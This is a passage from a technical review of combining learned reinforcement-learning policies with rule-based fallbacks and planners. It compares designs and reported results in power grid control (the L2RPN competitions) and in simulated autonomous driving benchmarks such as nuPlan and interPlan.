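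A dependent policy is therefore acceptable only if the filter will always be present and can be trusted. Suppose the filter misses one unsafe action in 1,000. If the policy proposes an unsafe action in half of all dangerous situations, an unsafe action will be carried out in one in 2,000 of them. If the policy proposes an unsafe action in only one dangerous situation in 1,000, the rate falls to one in a million, provided the policy and the filter fail independently.

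### Retraining while the fallback drives

Neural Simplex also uses handovers to improve the policy during operation. While the fallback has control, the policy keeps proposing actions, but the machine does not carry them out. The system simulates one step of each proposal, assigns a reward or a large penalty, and updates the policy. It returns control when a simulation of the updated policy shows no new handover within a set time, or when the machine is far enough from the switching boundary. In Phan and colleagues' simulated rover, for example, the policy regains control once the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away.

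The rover drove from 10,000 starting points to a target among 12 obstacles. The fallback took over in 456 of these runs, which led to about 71,000 updates. The researchers then tested the policy alone from 1,000 starting points. Before retraining, it reached the target in 865 runs and would have needed the fallback in 100. After retraining, it reached the target in 970 runs and would have needed the fallback in 8. Another 3 million samples of ordinary training helped less, probably because retraining concentrated on situations the rover encountered.

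In a second simulation, the policy gave insulin to a patient with diabetes, and the fallback switched the pump off. The fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. However, the researchers had deliberately stopped the initial training early, so the policy had a lot of room to improve. In the rover simulation, the obstacles also stayed in the same places throughout.

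Retraining changes only the policy, so it can't compensate for a fallback whose model is wrong. The fallback's model may have been wrong when the Neural Simplex system collided in Mao and colleagues' test on simulated ice.

### A planner as teacher

A conventional planner can also guide the policy before it has learned anything useful. Goldsztejn and Brafman (2024), in *Bridging the Gap*, used DWA, the planner that tries out short arcs, to teach a robot to drive through a simulated hospital. They filled the policy's initial training data with DWA's driving plus some random noise. During training, the policy then minimised

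$$-Q(s,\pi(s))+\lambda\,\|\pi(s)-a_T\|^2,$$

where $a_T$ is the action DWA would take and $\lambda=1$ sets the strength of its influence. Training took about six hours.

After training the policy, the researchers added a fallback, which follows the planned route at 0.5 m/s, and tuned the distance from obstacles at which it takes over. They chose this order partly to prevent the policy from exploiting the fallback. In simulation, the robot came within 30 centimetres of an obstacle 20.4% of the time with plain reinforcement learning, 11.4% with DWA's guidance and 3.5% with the fallback as well. The figure for DWA alone was 4.8%, lower than for the guided policy without the fallback. The difference between DWA and the full system is within the margin of error.

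In 18 trials with a real robot, people had to intervene 0.2 times per run on average with the combined system and 1.3 times with DWA. The combined system took slightly longer, 36.0 seconds compared with 33.3 for DWA, and oscillated more because of the switching.

In *HyLEAR*, Gupta and Klusch used a slow planner to train a neural network to choose a car's speed. During training, the car follows the planner's choice to accelerate, hold its speed or slow down 80% of the time, and takes each of the other two options 10% of the time. After training, the network chooses the speed alone, while a path planner and a ranked set of rules still choose the steering. They tested the system in the CARLA simulator on 12 types of dangerous scene, mostly based on pedestrian accidents in Germany.

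| Method | Crashes | Near misses | Training | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned speed control without the teacher | 21.4% | 9.2% | 10 days | 60 ms |
| Speed planner alone | 21.0% | 6.1% | None | 260 ms |
| HyLEAP: planner guided by a learned network | 19.3% | 7.4% | 5 days | 216 ms |
| HyLEAR: network taught by the planner | 19.9% | 8.5% | 3 days | 72 ms |

HyLEAR's clearest advantage is speed. Gupta and Klusch rate it safest because it stayed below their limits for crashes and near misses in five types of scene, compared with four for HyLEAP. However, HyLEAP had slightly fewer crashes and near misses overall. HyLEAR also had a better path planner and a pedestrian predictor that the other systems lacked, so the crash rates don't isolate the effect of the teaching.

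In one type of scene, parked cars blocked a lane and every method drove onto the pavement to avoid an oncoming car. HyLEAR then returned to the road, but the neural networks trained without its planner stayed partly on the pavement until they reached the goal.

### Inheriting the teacher's blind spots

A policy taught by its own fallback may fail in the same situations as the fallback, which would defeat much of the purpose of having two methods. Goldsztejn and Brafman's formula shows how this can happen. Suppose the critic's value falls by $\kappa(a-a^*)^2$ as the action moves away from the best one, $a^*$. The policy then settles at

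$$a=\frac{\kappa a^*+\lambda a_T}{\kappa+\lambda}.$$

If the best way past the delivery van is to drive at 4 m/s but the teacher always waits, a policy trained with equal weight on the two terms learns to drive at 2 m/s. It would then spend twice as long in the oncoming lane, which is worse than either overtaking at 4 m/s or waiting. Engineers can avoid this by reducing $\lambda$ to zero before training ends.

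The teacher also limits the data the policy learns from. Under HyLEAR's probabilities, the car takes one particular alternative to the planner's choice five times in a row only once in 100,000 attempts, so the data will hardly ever include a manoeuvre that takes several seconds and that the planner never chooses.

None of these studies looked for situations in which the teacher fails and then tested the trained policy there. Goldsztejn and Brafman reduce the risk by using different planners as teacher and fallback, but the policy and the fallback still share a laser-based map and a route planner.

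### Checks after training

Engineers should first track how often the partner intervenes per 1,000 steps during training and operation. In the docking experiment, this rate was about 880 for one unpenalised group and below 2 for the group that learned to keep to the limits. A falling rate is a good sign only if the machine still completes its task, because a policy that never moves needs no corrections. If the rate rises during operation, conditions may have changed.

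The next check is to switch the partner off in a simulator and run the policy from the same starting states as before. As the docking results showed, engineers need to count broken limits as well as completed tasks. They should repeat the check with several random seeds and after every retraining.

Finally, they should test the policy from the states in which the fallback returns control. Hamilton and colleagues started every docking test with a stationary spacecraft at least 100 metres away, and Phan and colleagues tested their retrained policies from random starting states. Such tests can miss failures like the one in *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026). A policy that had learned the best route through a simple maze from the usual start struggled to reach the goal from a misleading start. Further training by trial and error helped only slowly, because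 the policy had few successes to learn from.

For the car behind the van, the important starting state is the one after it abandons an attempt to overtake. The car is stationary, perhaps only 5 metres from the van, and has less room to steer out than on its first approach. Engineers can record many such states, run the policy from each, and count how often it needs another handover within the next few seconds. If the policy needs handovers much more often than it does from ordinary starts, they should add these states to its training.

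## Results in power grid control

Many teams have built combined systems for the same power grid task, which makes their designs directly comparable. The task comes from Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), a series of competitions that the French grid operator RTE launched in 2019. Most leading entries combine a learned policy with engineers' rules and a simulator, and the more recent ones add an optimiser.

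### The task

Each team enters an agent, a program that operates a simulated grid in five-minute steps. An episode in the recent competitions lasts a week, or 2,016 steps. The largest grid has 118 substations, 186 lines and 62 generators.

A line's *loading* is the flow through it as a percentage of its thermal limit. Above 100%, the line overheats and may sag dangerously close to the ground. If the overload lasts for three consecutive steps, the simulator disconnects the line (Lehna, Holzhüter and colleagues, 2024, *HUGO*). This can overload other lines. The episode ends early if any generator or consumer loses its connection to the grid. Planned maintenance takes some lines out of service, and in many of the competitions an opponent program also disconnects lines without warning. In the 2023 version, it can disconnect up to three lines at once, one in each of three areas.

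The agent can respond by changing the grid's *topology*, which elements connect to which. Each substation has two busbars, conductors that join the lines, generators and consumers attached to them. Normally everything is on one busbar. Moving some elements to the other splits the substation in two and changes the path the power takes, at almost no cost. The agent can also *redispatch* generators, raising the output of one power station and lowering that of another, but grid operators have to compensate the producers. Its other options are to curtail wind and solar power or use batteries.

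For a substation with $n$ elements, of which $m$ are not lines, van der Sar and colleagues give the number of possible settings as

$$2^{\,n-1}-(2^{m}-1).$$

The first term counts the ways to divide the elements between two interchangeable busbars, and the second subtracts the settings that leave generators or consumers on a busbar without a line. A substation with nine lines, two generators and one consumer has 2,041 settings, and a tenth line would raise this to 4,089. The whole 118-substation grid has 72,957 settings.

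On a 14-substation grid, an exhaustive search simulated 178 settings in 0.49 seconds. At that speed, checking 72,957 settings would take 200 seconds of each five-minute step. But the 2023 rules let agents change one substation in each of the three areas at once. If the settings were evenly divided among the areas, there would be about $1.4\times10^{13}$ combinations, and checking them all just one step ahead would take more than 1,200 years.

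In the 2022 competition, an agent scored 0 points if it did as well as one that never acts and 80 if it completed every episode. It could earn up to 20 more by reducing energy losses and operating costs. In 2023, the organisers added separate scores for avoiding curtailment of renewables and for warning a human operator in time.

### One decision, step by step

A typical combined agent makes each decision as follows:

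1. It finds the highest loading on any line. If this is below an activation threshold, such as 98%, it makes no new intervention.
2. Otherwise, the learned policy ranks the topology changes on a list prepared before operation.
3. The simulator predicts the loadings that the most promising changes would produce. If one of them solves the problem, the agent carries it out.
4. If none does, an optimiser calculates a redispatch. In some agents it first keeps the current topology, then tries the best topologies from step 3.

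Suppose lines A and B can each carry 200 megawatts (MW), and the failure of a nearby line raises the loading on A from 84% to 108%. Moving 1 MW of generation from a power station that feeds A to one on the other side reduces the flow on A by 0.4 MW. The power stations can shift at most 30 MW in one step.

| Option simulated | Line A | Line B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 108% | 76% | A disconnects if the overload lasts |
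| Topology change 1 | 103% | 82% | Not enough |
| Topology change 2 | 90% | 113% | Moves the overload to B |
| Topology change 3 | 101% | 88% | Best change, but not enough |
| Redispatch of 30 MW, current topology | 102% | 78% | Not enough |
| Topology change 3 and redispatch of 20 MW | 97% | 90% | Carried out |

Redispatch alone would need to shift 55 MW to bring A down to 97%, which is more than the power stations can manage in one step. The topology change reduces the required shift to 20 MW. *Power Grid Congestion Management* (2022) describes the winning agent of 2022, which also combined a learned topology search with redispatch and reduced the average amount of required redispatch by 60%.

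The policy in this design mainly determines which options the simulator checks. The agent may miss a good solution if the policy ranks the options poorly, but it can still reject a change that would immediately overload a line. The check is limited because it usually covers only the next five minutes and the forecast contains errors.

### Choosing the activation threshold

One of the two winning teams in 2019 introduced the activation threshold, and nearly all later teams adopted it. Unnecessary switching can destabilise a healthy grid, and a policy trained with a threshold doesn't have to learn when to leave the grid alone. Van der Sar and colleagues found thresholds between 60% and 100%, with a median of 95% overall and 98% on the 118-substation grid.

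Some teams use a lower threshold in training than in operation. One team, whose agent came second in one part of a 2020 competition, trained its policy at 90% but used 99.9% in the final system. A lower threshold gives the policy more decisions to learn from, but if the threshold is too low, the policy again has to learn to do nothing in safe conditions.

The threshold also changes how training assigns rewards, because the policy may not act again for hours. If its next decision comes $k$ steps later, Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, credit the first decision with

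$$R=\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\gamma^{j}r_{t+j}$$

and discount the value of the next one by $\gamma^k$. A switch that keeps the grid safe all afternoon thus earns the rewards of the whole afternoon.

Many agents have a second, lower threshold for returning substations to their normal settings. *Multi-Agent System Improved from L2RPN2023 Challenge Victory* describes a successor to one of the 2023 agents. The new agent intervenes above 99% and starts restoring the original topology below 90%. The gap makes the agent less likely to undo a change it still needs.

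A threshold gives no early warning of a sudden outage. In the example, A jumped from 84% to 108% between two steps. The agent then had only a few steps before disconnection, so a remedy requiring a long sequence of switches would have come too late.

Lehna and colleagues address this by acting earlier and aiming for a complete *target topology*, an arrangement of all the substations that has proved stable in simulations. Their agent starts looking for a target at a loading of 85% and may take several steps to reach it. Above 95%, it uses its learned policy to choose individual changes. Adding the targets raised the agent's competition score by 10% and its median survival time by 25%. This improvement did not require the policy to learn anything new, because the targets come from a search that counts how often a rule-based agent settles in each topology.

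### The Artelys agent

The French company Artelys specialises in optimisation and energy modelling. Its 2023 entry combined a learned topology policy with a redispatch optimiser and expert rules for special cases. Artelys' *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024) describes how the company trained the policy:

1. Engineers simulated many topology changes and kept those that most consistently relieved overloads.
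2. A search program chose the best change from this shorter list in many situations, producing a set of examples.
3. A neural network learned to imitate those choices.
4. PPO then trained the network further, so that it could take account of how a situation develops over time.

The optimiser minimises cost and carbon emissions while reducing the flow on overloaded lines. The engineers made the problem convex, meaning that any locally best solution is also the best overall, so that the optimiser would run fast enough. It uses redispatching in preference to curtailing renewables. Another component restores the original settings when conditions allow. It can do this in one area while another part of the agent handles an overload elsewhere.

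The agent finished first on the private leaderboard, which used test scenarios the teams had not seen.

| Entry | Total | Operation | Renewables | Warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artelys | 64.96 | 61.52 | 85.10 | 61.13 |
| Second | 64.11 | 61.93 | 98.10 | 48.97 |
| Third | 60.82 | 59.44 | 90.14 | 46.55 |

The totals match weights of 60% for operation, 15% for renewables and 25% for warnings. Without the warning score, the second entry would have led 69.2 to 66.2, so Artelys won because its agent was better at predicting when it would fail.

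Accounts of the final ranking differ. Lair, Bossavy and colleagues (2024), in *Using Reinforcement and Optimization for grid operation*, also report that Artelys ranked first on the private leaderboard, but van der Sar and colleagues list an agent called LJN first and Artelys second. The two agents have very similar designs, so the disagreement matters little for judging the approach.

The organisers also tested the agents on a more realistic simulator. The Artelys agent's combined score for operation and renewables fell from 66.24 to 61.74, then rose to 63.29 after retraining on a few scenarios. The initial drop of only 7% is encouraging, although both simulators modelled an artificial grid.

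Artelys did not report any test with the policy, optimiser or rules removed, so its score is evidence for the whole system but doesn't show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

### What learning adds

Other competition results suggest that an agent with a good list of actions and a simulator can perform well without reinforcement learning. In 2022, the second- and third-placed agents used no learning. The second-placed team had tried reinforcement learning but could not improve on its search through 314 topology changes, which was supported by an optimiser.

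In 2023, Lehna and colleagues published an earlier version of their agent and compared it with a purely rule-based one. They added topology changes that would keep the grid stable even if one more line failed, and a rule for returning to the original topology. These improvements raised the rule-based agent's performance by 27%. The two agents then performed about equally well, but the learned one needed much less computing time.

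Van der Sar and colleagues measured this trade-off on the 14-substation grid. With no opponent attacking lines, exhaustive search among the sensible settings survived every episode. A PPO policy survived 87% of the steps on average, compared with 21% for doing nothing. The search took 370 milliseconds per decision and the policy about 2. When the opponent was active, neither method completed an episode. The search survived 9% of the steps, and the policy survived less than 6%, even when it had been trained against the opponent. These agents could not redispatch generators, so the results don't measure what a full combined system can do.

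Learning therefore appears most useful for reducing the number of simulations. The successor to the LJN agent uses a network trained by imitation, without reinforcement learning, to pick 20 promising changes for the simulator to test. The optimiser takes over if none of them works. In its best configuration, the system completed 150 of 208 simulated weeks. It made 95% of its decisions in less than 0.06 seconds, and the slowest took 7 seconds.

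That test also compared ways of coordinating the three areas. When each area chose its actions independently, the system completed 135 weeks. When the areas acted in order of priority, it completed 150, but treating the whole grid as one area did almost as well, with 149. Dividing the grid makes each search smaller, but a switch in one area can overload a line in another.

Preparing a short list of actions also limits the agent, which can't use an option that isn't on the list, as with PDM-Closed's 15 candidates. The 2022 winner kept about 2,000 of the 72,957 settings, and other successful agents kept only a few hundred. The list also has to be rebuilt for every grid.

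Dogoulis and Cordy try to avoid a fixed list. They train a network to predict the highest line loading after each possible action, then keep only the actions with the lowest predictions in the current situation, 64 of them on the 14-substation grid and 512 on larger grids. A policy trained with PPO chooses among these, with its preferences adjusted by the predicted loadings:

$$\text{adjusted score}=\text{policy score}-\frac{\beta}{\tau}\times\text{predicted highest loading}.$$

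The constants $\beta$ and $\tau$ control how strongly the prediction affects the choice. On the 14-substation grid, this method survived as long as exhaustive search. On a 36-substation grid, it obtained 95% of the search's reward in about one two-hundredth of the time. The 118-substation grid was much harder:

| Agent | Average survival in a 7-day episode | Time per step |
|---|---|---|
| PPO policy without the loading predictions | 9 hours | 18 ms |
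| Policy with loading predictions | 36 hours | 32 ms |
| LJN without its optimiser | 60 hours | 81 ms |

LJN, the most heavily engineered of the three, still performed clearly better. One reason is that it could act in several areas at once, while the new method made only one change per step. The comparison covers only five test weeks, but at an average of 60 hours, topology changes alone fell far short of keeping this grid running for a week.

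Attempts to remove all expert rules have produced results only on small grids. One of the two winners in 2019 used reinforcement learning without simulating its proposals, on a grid with 14 substations. *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (Anguiano-Batanero, Fernández and Barbero, 2025) removed both expert knowledge and simulation of future states. Its agent can also act when no line is in danger, so it can reduce energy losses in normal operation. It did so consistently in 20 scenarios, on a grid with only five substations. The agent still used an action mask to block changes that were invalid in the current state. The number of possible settings grows so quickly with grid size that success on five substations is weak evidence that the method would work on 118.

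### From simulated grids to control rooms

The competitions simplify several parts of an operator's job. The simulator keeps voltages within range and balances supply with demand, so the agent deals mainly with overloaded lines. It receives complete data about an artificial grid and can train on 832 simulated weeks, almost 16 years of operation. Each substation has only two busbars.

Grid operators typically follow the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to remain secure after the failure of any single component. The competition's opponent causes only some of these failures, so surviving its attacks doesn't prove that the grid could have survived every other failure. To check 20 proposed changes against the loss of each of 186 lines, an agent would need 3,720 simulations for one decision.

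Real systems can be much larger. In *Trusted-AI tools to support operators in the Energy Transition*, Renault (2026), who directs research at Artelys, describes a conventional simulation platform for a European region whose combined grid model has 120,000 nodes. The platform has five minutes to complete a security analysis covering 10,000 possible failures and 6,000 monitored elements at 24 points in time. Renault identifies data supply as a main obstacle to moving agents into control rooms, because engineers need suitable datasets to train and validate the models, then reliable data to run them.

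Grid operators also want assistants for human operators rather than the fully autonomous systems the competitions test, and the organisers' *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021) proposes such assistants. In a later competition, described in *Learning to run a power network with trust*, agents had to warn the operator when they had little confidence in their proposed actions. Each alarm used part of a limited attention budget, because an operator can't deal with constant alarms.

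In this arrangement, the operator is the fallback and the alarm is a switching rule. But the competition scored alarms with a formula, and no person received them. A high score therefore shows that an agent can anticipate some of its own failures, but not whether an operator could understand the situation in time and find a better action.

Artelys and the Dutch grid operator TenneT are developing a decision support tool that includes day-ahead plans for topology changes. Artelys's 2024 account reports no results from trials with operators and says the agents still need validation on real networks and data. The company thinks human-machine interfaces are probably the most important remaining problem. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, promising grid AI tools from research and pilots remain underused because planners and operators are reluctant to adopt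 methods they can't fully understand or trust.

A cautious first trial would run an agent in *shadow mode*, where it receives live data and makes recommendations but can't control the grid. The developers of LJN's successor propose this as the first stage of deployment. Engineers could check whether the data arrive on time, how often the agent finds a permissible action, and whether operators consider its advice useful. They would still need a simulator to estimate what would have happened if the operators had followed the advice.

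## Results in simulated driving

Several combined driving systems use the rule-based planner PDM-Closed. PDM+PPO pairs it with a policy trained by self-play, while Mosaic and SAH-Drive pair it with planners trained on recorded driving. HyPlan combines a different planner with reinforcement learning.

### Closed-loop benchmarks and PDM-Closed

In an *open-loop* driving test, a recording of real traffic plays unchanged, and the planner earns points for predicting where the human driver went. In a *closed-loop* test, the planner drives the car, so an early mistake affects the rest of the scene. The nuPlan benchmark starts each 15-second scene from a moment in its 1,300 hours of recorded driving. The other vehicles either replay their recorded paths or move according to IDM, a car-following formula. Causing a collision, leaving the road, driving against the traffic or making too little progress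 usually reduces the planner's score for a scene to zero. Otherwise the planner earns up to 100 points for progress, time to collision, speed and comfort.

PDM-Closed builds its 15 candidates from five target speeds, between 20% and 100% of the speed limit, and three positions (the centre of the lane and one metre to either side). It simulates how the car would follow each candidate and scores the results with a function that closely resembles nuPlan's. If the best candidate would collide within two seconds, the car brakes hard instead. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* compares planners on val14, a set of 1,118 common scenes, with IDM controlling the other cars. PDM-Closed scored 92, IDM alone 77, and the best learned planner 72. PDM-Closed's score fell to 89 without the side positions and to 86 without the forecast of other vehicles' movements.

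The entry that won the 2023 nuPlan competition also contained a learned network, which corrected only the part of each trajectory more than two seconds ahead. The simulator uses the first two seconds to steer the car, so the network did not change how the car drove. It improved the entry's score because a third of the competition score came from open-loop prediction. On val14, adding the network to PDM-Closed raised the average of the three scores from 76 to 90. When the researchers let the network correct the whole trajectory, the closed-loop score dropped from 92 to 58.

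The competition's three runners-up started from a learned prediction and added an optimiser, a collision check or a game-theoretic step. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) concludes from the competition that learned planners need such additional processing in closed-loop driving. GigaFlow's self-play policy, which uses no such processing, has since beaten that generation of planners.

### PDM+PPO

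*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* introduced PDM+PPO together with BehaviorBench in May 2026. Its learned part is the self-play policy that trained with the simpler of the benchmark's two rewards. At each step, the combined planner does the following:

1. It generates PDM-Closed's 15 candidates and scores them.
2. If any candidate scores above zero, it executes the best one.
3. If all 15 score zero, because each would collide, leave the road or make no progress, it takes the eight actions that the learned policy considers most promising, out of 91.
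4. It simulates one second of driving for each of these, using PDM-Closed's constant-velocity forecast of the other vehicles. It scores the results for collisions, road departures, progress, comfort and lane position, and executes the best.

The scoring in the last step adds considerations that the policy's reward left out, such as comfort. The published algorithm has no further fallback, so if all eight simulations end in a collision, the planner still executes one of the actions.

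The table shows the results among IDM cars, for the benchmark's 1,000 interactive and 1,000 random scenes.

| Scenes | Planner | Score | At-fault collisions | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive | PDM-Closed | 24.0 | 1.7% | 24.8% |
| Interactive | Learned policy | 46.7 | 4.0% | 80.2% |
| Interactive | PDM+PPO | 48.5 | 0.5% | 66.7% |
| Random | PDM-Closed | 63.7 | 1.2% | 67.7% |
| Random | Learned policy | 58.8 | 1.4% | 92.2% |
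| Random | PDM+PPO | 65.8 | 0.8% | 90.1% |

The combination had the highest score in both sets. In the interactive scenes, it reached its goal less often than the learned policy alone, but made up for this with smoother and better-centred driving. It scored about 73 points per completed scene, compared with the policy's 58. It also caused 5 collisions, compared with 40 for the policy and 17 for the rules.

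Some of these differences could be due to chance. The researchers give no error bars, because repeating the training would have taken too much computing time. The goal rates allow a rough estimate, since a scene scores zero unless the car reaches its goal. In interactive scenes, the combination leads the policy by 1.8 points, but the 95% margin would be about 2.6 points if the two had driven in separate sets of 1,000 scenes. In random scenes, it leads the rules by 2.1 points, and the margin on the same assumption would be about 3. The planners drove in the same scenes, so the real margins are probably smaller, but only scene-by-scene results would show by how much. The combination's leads of more than 24 points over the rules in interactive scenes and 7 over the policy in random ones are well outside these margins.

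Tests with other traffic also favor the combination. The benchmark has eight kinds of traffic, including replayed human drivers, cars that imitate human driving, and self-play policies with cautious or aggressive settings. The combination had the best score with all eight in random scenes and with seven in interactive ones, leading by up to about 8 points. The exception was interactive traffic driven by copies of the learned policy, where the policy scored about the same alone (59.5) as with the rules (59.4). The policy alone reached its goal in 97% of these scenes, but applying the rules first lowered this to 85%.

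The learned policy in the table executes its actions directly, while the combination first simulates and scores eight actions. The researchers did not test the policy with these simulations but without PDM-Closed, so they cannot say how much the rules contributed. The simulations clearly matter, because even one step of lookahead raised the combination's score sharply. But looking more than one second ahead lowered the score in interactive scenes. The researchers attribute this drop to the constant-velocity forecast, in which no other driver responds to the car.

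The combination gained little on the older benchmarks. nuPlan's simulator is too slow for the one-second simulations, so the planner executed the policy's most likely action instead. The combination scored 92.5 on val14, compared with 92.1 for PDM-Closed and 67.2 for the policy. Its lead over PDM-Closed is equivalent to four of the 1,118 scenes going from zero to full marks. On interPlan, the set of 80 unusual scenes, the combination scored 43.2, compared with 41.7 for PDM-Closed and 42.1 for the policy, so its lead over either part amounts to about one scene. The combination also got no further along its routes than PDM-Closed, which suggests that the rules were in control most of the time.

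The one-second check would not be enough for the car behind the delivery van. Suppose all 15 candidates keep the car stationary, so the learned policy takes over and proposes pulling out at 5 m/s. An oncoming car is 70 metres away, travelling at 15 m/s. The two cars would meet after 3.5 seconds, but after one second they are still 50 metres apart, so the simulation shows no collision. Passing the van safely requires a check that covers either the whole manoeuvre or the way back into the lane.

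### HyPlan

PDM+PPO gives the policy control when the rules fail. *HyPlan* (Pfaffmann, Klusch and Steinmetz, 2025) instead keeps a planner in charge of the car's speed and uses a learned critic to shorten the planner's search. A path planner chooses the steering, and the speed planner decides whether to accelerate, hold speed or slow down. Because the car can't observe some facts, such as where a pedestrian intends to go, the speed planner works with a *belief*, a probability for each possible situation. It builds a tree of the beliefs that could follow from each action.

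For every belief $b$ in the tree, the planner keeps an upper estimate $U(b)$ and a lower estimate $L(b)$ of the future reward, and it stops searching below $b$ once the two are close. The critic supplies $U(b)$. The lower estimate combines a simple pessimistic formula, $L_0(b)$, with the critic's value, according to the confidence $\varphi$ in that value:

$$L(b)=(1-\varphi)\,L_0(b)+\varphi\,U(b),\qquad U(b)-L(b)=(1-\varphi)\,\bigl(U(b)-L_0(b)\bigr).$$

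If the critic's value is 10 and the pessimistic formula gives −50, the gap is 60 with no confidence in the critic but only 6 with a confidence of 0.9. With a gap of 6, the planner may stop immediately. This saves time if the critic is right, but if it is wrong, the planner may never examine the branch in which a pedestrian steps out.

The system measures confidence by evaluating the network ten times with different units switched off at random. The more the ten values agree, the higher the confidence. But the values can agree and still be wrong, so the researchers ran the trained system in separate scenes and recorded how large the critic's errors were relative to its apparent uncertainty. They then used these records to calibrate later values and confidences.

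The HyPlan experiments used about 23,000 scenes in the CARLA simulator, half of them for testing, covering nine types of dangerous pedestrian crossing. They also included HyLEAP and HyLEAR, the earlier systems from Klusch's group, which had previously been tested on a different set of scenes.

| Method | Crashes | Near misses | Time to goal | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 18.4% | 18.9% | 16.9 s | 251 ms |
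| Learned policy alone | 14.6% | 10.2% | 12.7 s | 33 ms |
| HyLEAR | 13.8% | 14.2% | 15.2 s | 41 ms |
| HyLEAP | 13.3% | 13.4% | 16.5 s | 226 ms |
| LEADER: learned model directs the planner to risky behaviour | 12.6% | 16.7% | 16.7 s | 267 ms |
| HyPlan | 12.4% | 8.0% | 20.0 s | 161 ms |

HyPlan had the fewest crashes and near misses. Its crash rate was only 0.3 percentage points lower than LEADER's, which is within the margin of error even if all the test scenes are treated as independent. Its advantage in near misses is much clearer. HyPlan also took the longest to reach the goal, 57% longer than the learned policy, and Pfaffmann and colleagues attribute this to more cautious driving. Some of its safety may therefore come from driving more slowly.

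HyPlan examined about 16 beliefs per decision, compared with 543 for the planner alone. But its planning time was only 39% shorter, because evaluating the network took up more than three quarters of it.

The researchers also removed parts of the system one at a time, but they describe the results without figures. Without calibration, the critic was overconfident and the planner stopped searching too early. This variant was the fastest and least safe. The safest and slowest variant kept calibration but never cut the search short. Stopping early therefore reduced safety somewhat even with calibration, but by less than without it.

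### Mosaic and SAH-Drive

Mosaic and SAH-Drive provide evidence about how to combine two planners, but they do not show what reinforcement learning can add, because their learned parts were trained on demonstrations.

*Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) combines PDM-Closed with FlowDrive\*, a learned planner with some rule-based processing, and gives neither priority. Each planner proposes a trajectory at every step, and a shared verifier rejects any that would cause a collision within two seconds if the other vehicles kept their velocities. A scoring function then picks the better of the remaining proposals. It multiplies together scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, driving in the right direction and making progress, then multiplies the result by a weighted average of scores for time to collision, progress and comfort. If the verifier rejects both proposals,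 the car brakes at 8 m/s².

The researchers ran the system on val14 with different parts removed. Both planners normally have their own emergency check, which works only below 5 m/s and brakes half as hard.

| Configuration | Score | At-fault collisions | Scenes scoring zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed with its own check | 92.2 | 25 | 35 |
| FlowDrive\* with its own check | 93.0 | 25 | 32 |
| Both planners, no check | 92.8 | 40 | 38 |
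| PDM-Closed with the shared verifier | 92.4 | 17 | 28 |
| FlowDrive\* with the shared verifier | 93.4 | 15 | 23 |
| Mosaic: both planners with the shared verifier | 94.2 | 16 | 17 |

The stricter verifier and stronger brakes account for the reduction in collisions, since either planner equipped with them did as well alone as the pair did. The second planner mainly helped the car finish scenes in which the other would have scored zero. But in 4 of the 14 scene types, Mosaic scored up to 2.4 points below the better of its two planners.

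The two planners also failed together far more often than independent planners would. The verifier rejected PDM-Closed's proposal in 0.45% of steps and FlowDrive\*'s in 0.37%. If these failures were unrelated, both would occur together in about 3 of the 166,806 steps, but they did so in 197. When one planner failed, the other still had an acceptable proposal roughly 70% of the time, which is useful but much less than the separate failure rates suggest. The verifier probably causes some of the overlap because it applies the same simple forecast to both planners.

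*SAH-Drive* (Fan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) pairs PDM-Closed with a diffusion model, a network that generates varied trajectories by gradually removing noise. The system scores both planners' trajectories and rates each planner's best as excellent, ordinary or poor. If only one is poor, the other planner gets control. If both are poor, the diffusion planner gets control so that it can look for a way out. If neither is poor, the system compares two running weights, which rise when a planner's score is above the threshold for excellent and fall when it is below. A further rule returns control to PDM-Closed after a series of excellent scores, and another switches to the diffusion planner if low scores persist and the car seems trapped.

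When the learned planner wins, the system averages its trajectory with PDM-Closed's best, giving much more weight to the higher-scoring one. If the scores are similar, averaging could be dangerous because a path halfway between passing the van and stopping behind it may lead into the van's rear corner.

SAH-Drive scored 64 on interPlan, compared with 62 for its learned part alone and 40 for its rules alone. Adding the rules to the learned planner helped with jaywalkers but lowered the score in construction zones from 79 to 72. Other choices affected the overall score by more than the 2 points gained from the combination. Halving or doubling the size of the network's internal features reduced the score to 53 and 56, respectively, and training on nearly ten times as much data reduced it from 65 to 59. On common scenes, SAH-Drive scored 90, slightly below PDM-Closed's 92.

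The learned planner had control 7% of the time in one ordinary scene and 43% in an overtaking scene. Using it only part of the time kept the total computing time close to PDM-Closed's, but the slowest decisions took about a second. A simulation can pause during a decision, but a real car travelling at 10 m/s would cover about 10 metres.

Fan and colleagues also applied their switching rule to two other learned planners, PlanTF and Pluto. The table compares the interPlan results of all these combinations. Each scene is worth 1.25 points.

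| Combination | Rules alone | Learned part alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM+PPO | 41.7 | 42.1 | 43.2 |
| Mosaic | 42.7 | 44.1 | 54.1 |
| SAH-Drive | 40 | 62 | 64 |
| SAH-Drive's switching rule with Pluto | 42 | 48 | 49 |
| SAH-Drive's switching rule with PlanTF | 42 | 33 | 40 |

On val14, the PlanTF and Pluto combinations scored 78 and 79, about 13 points below the rules alone (PDM-Closed). But on a set of difficult nuPlan scenes, they scored 80 and 81, well above either component alone. The same switching rule can therefore raise scores in difficult scenes and lower them considerably in ordinary ones.

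None of these combinations clearly beat the simpler alternatives on interPlan. The 60-candidate version of PDM-Closed, which uses no learning, did about as well as SAH-Drive, and the self-play policy TerraZero scored 70.9 on its own. TerraZero also matched Mosaic on val14.

Hallgarten and colleagues had a large language model choose whether to follow the lane, merge, overtake or wait, while PDM-Closed planned the motion. This combination scored 53 on interPlan with one language model but only 40 with another. The system often switched between overtaking and waiting until the car was stuck behind the obstacle. Requiring it to keep each choice for a minimum time might reduce this problem.

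### Scores, scenes and traffic

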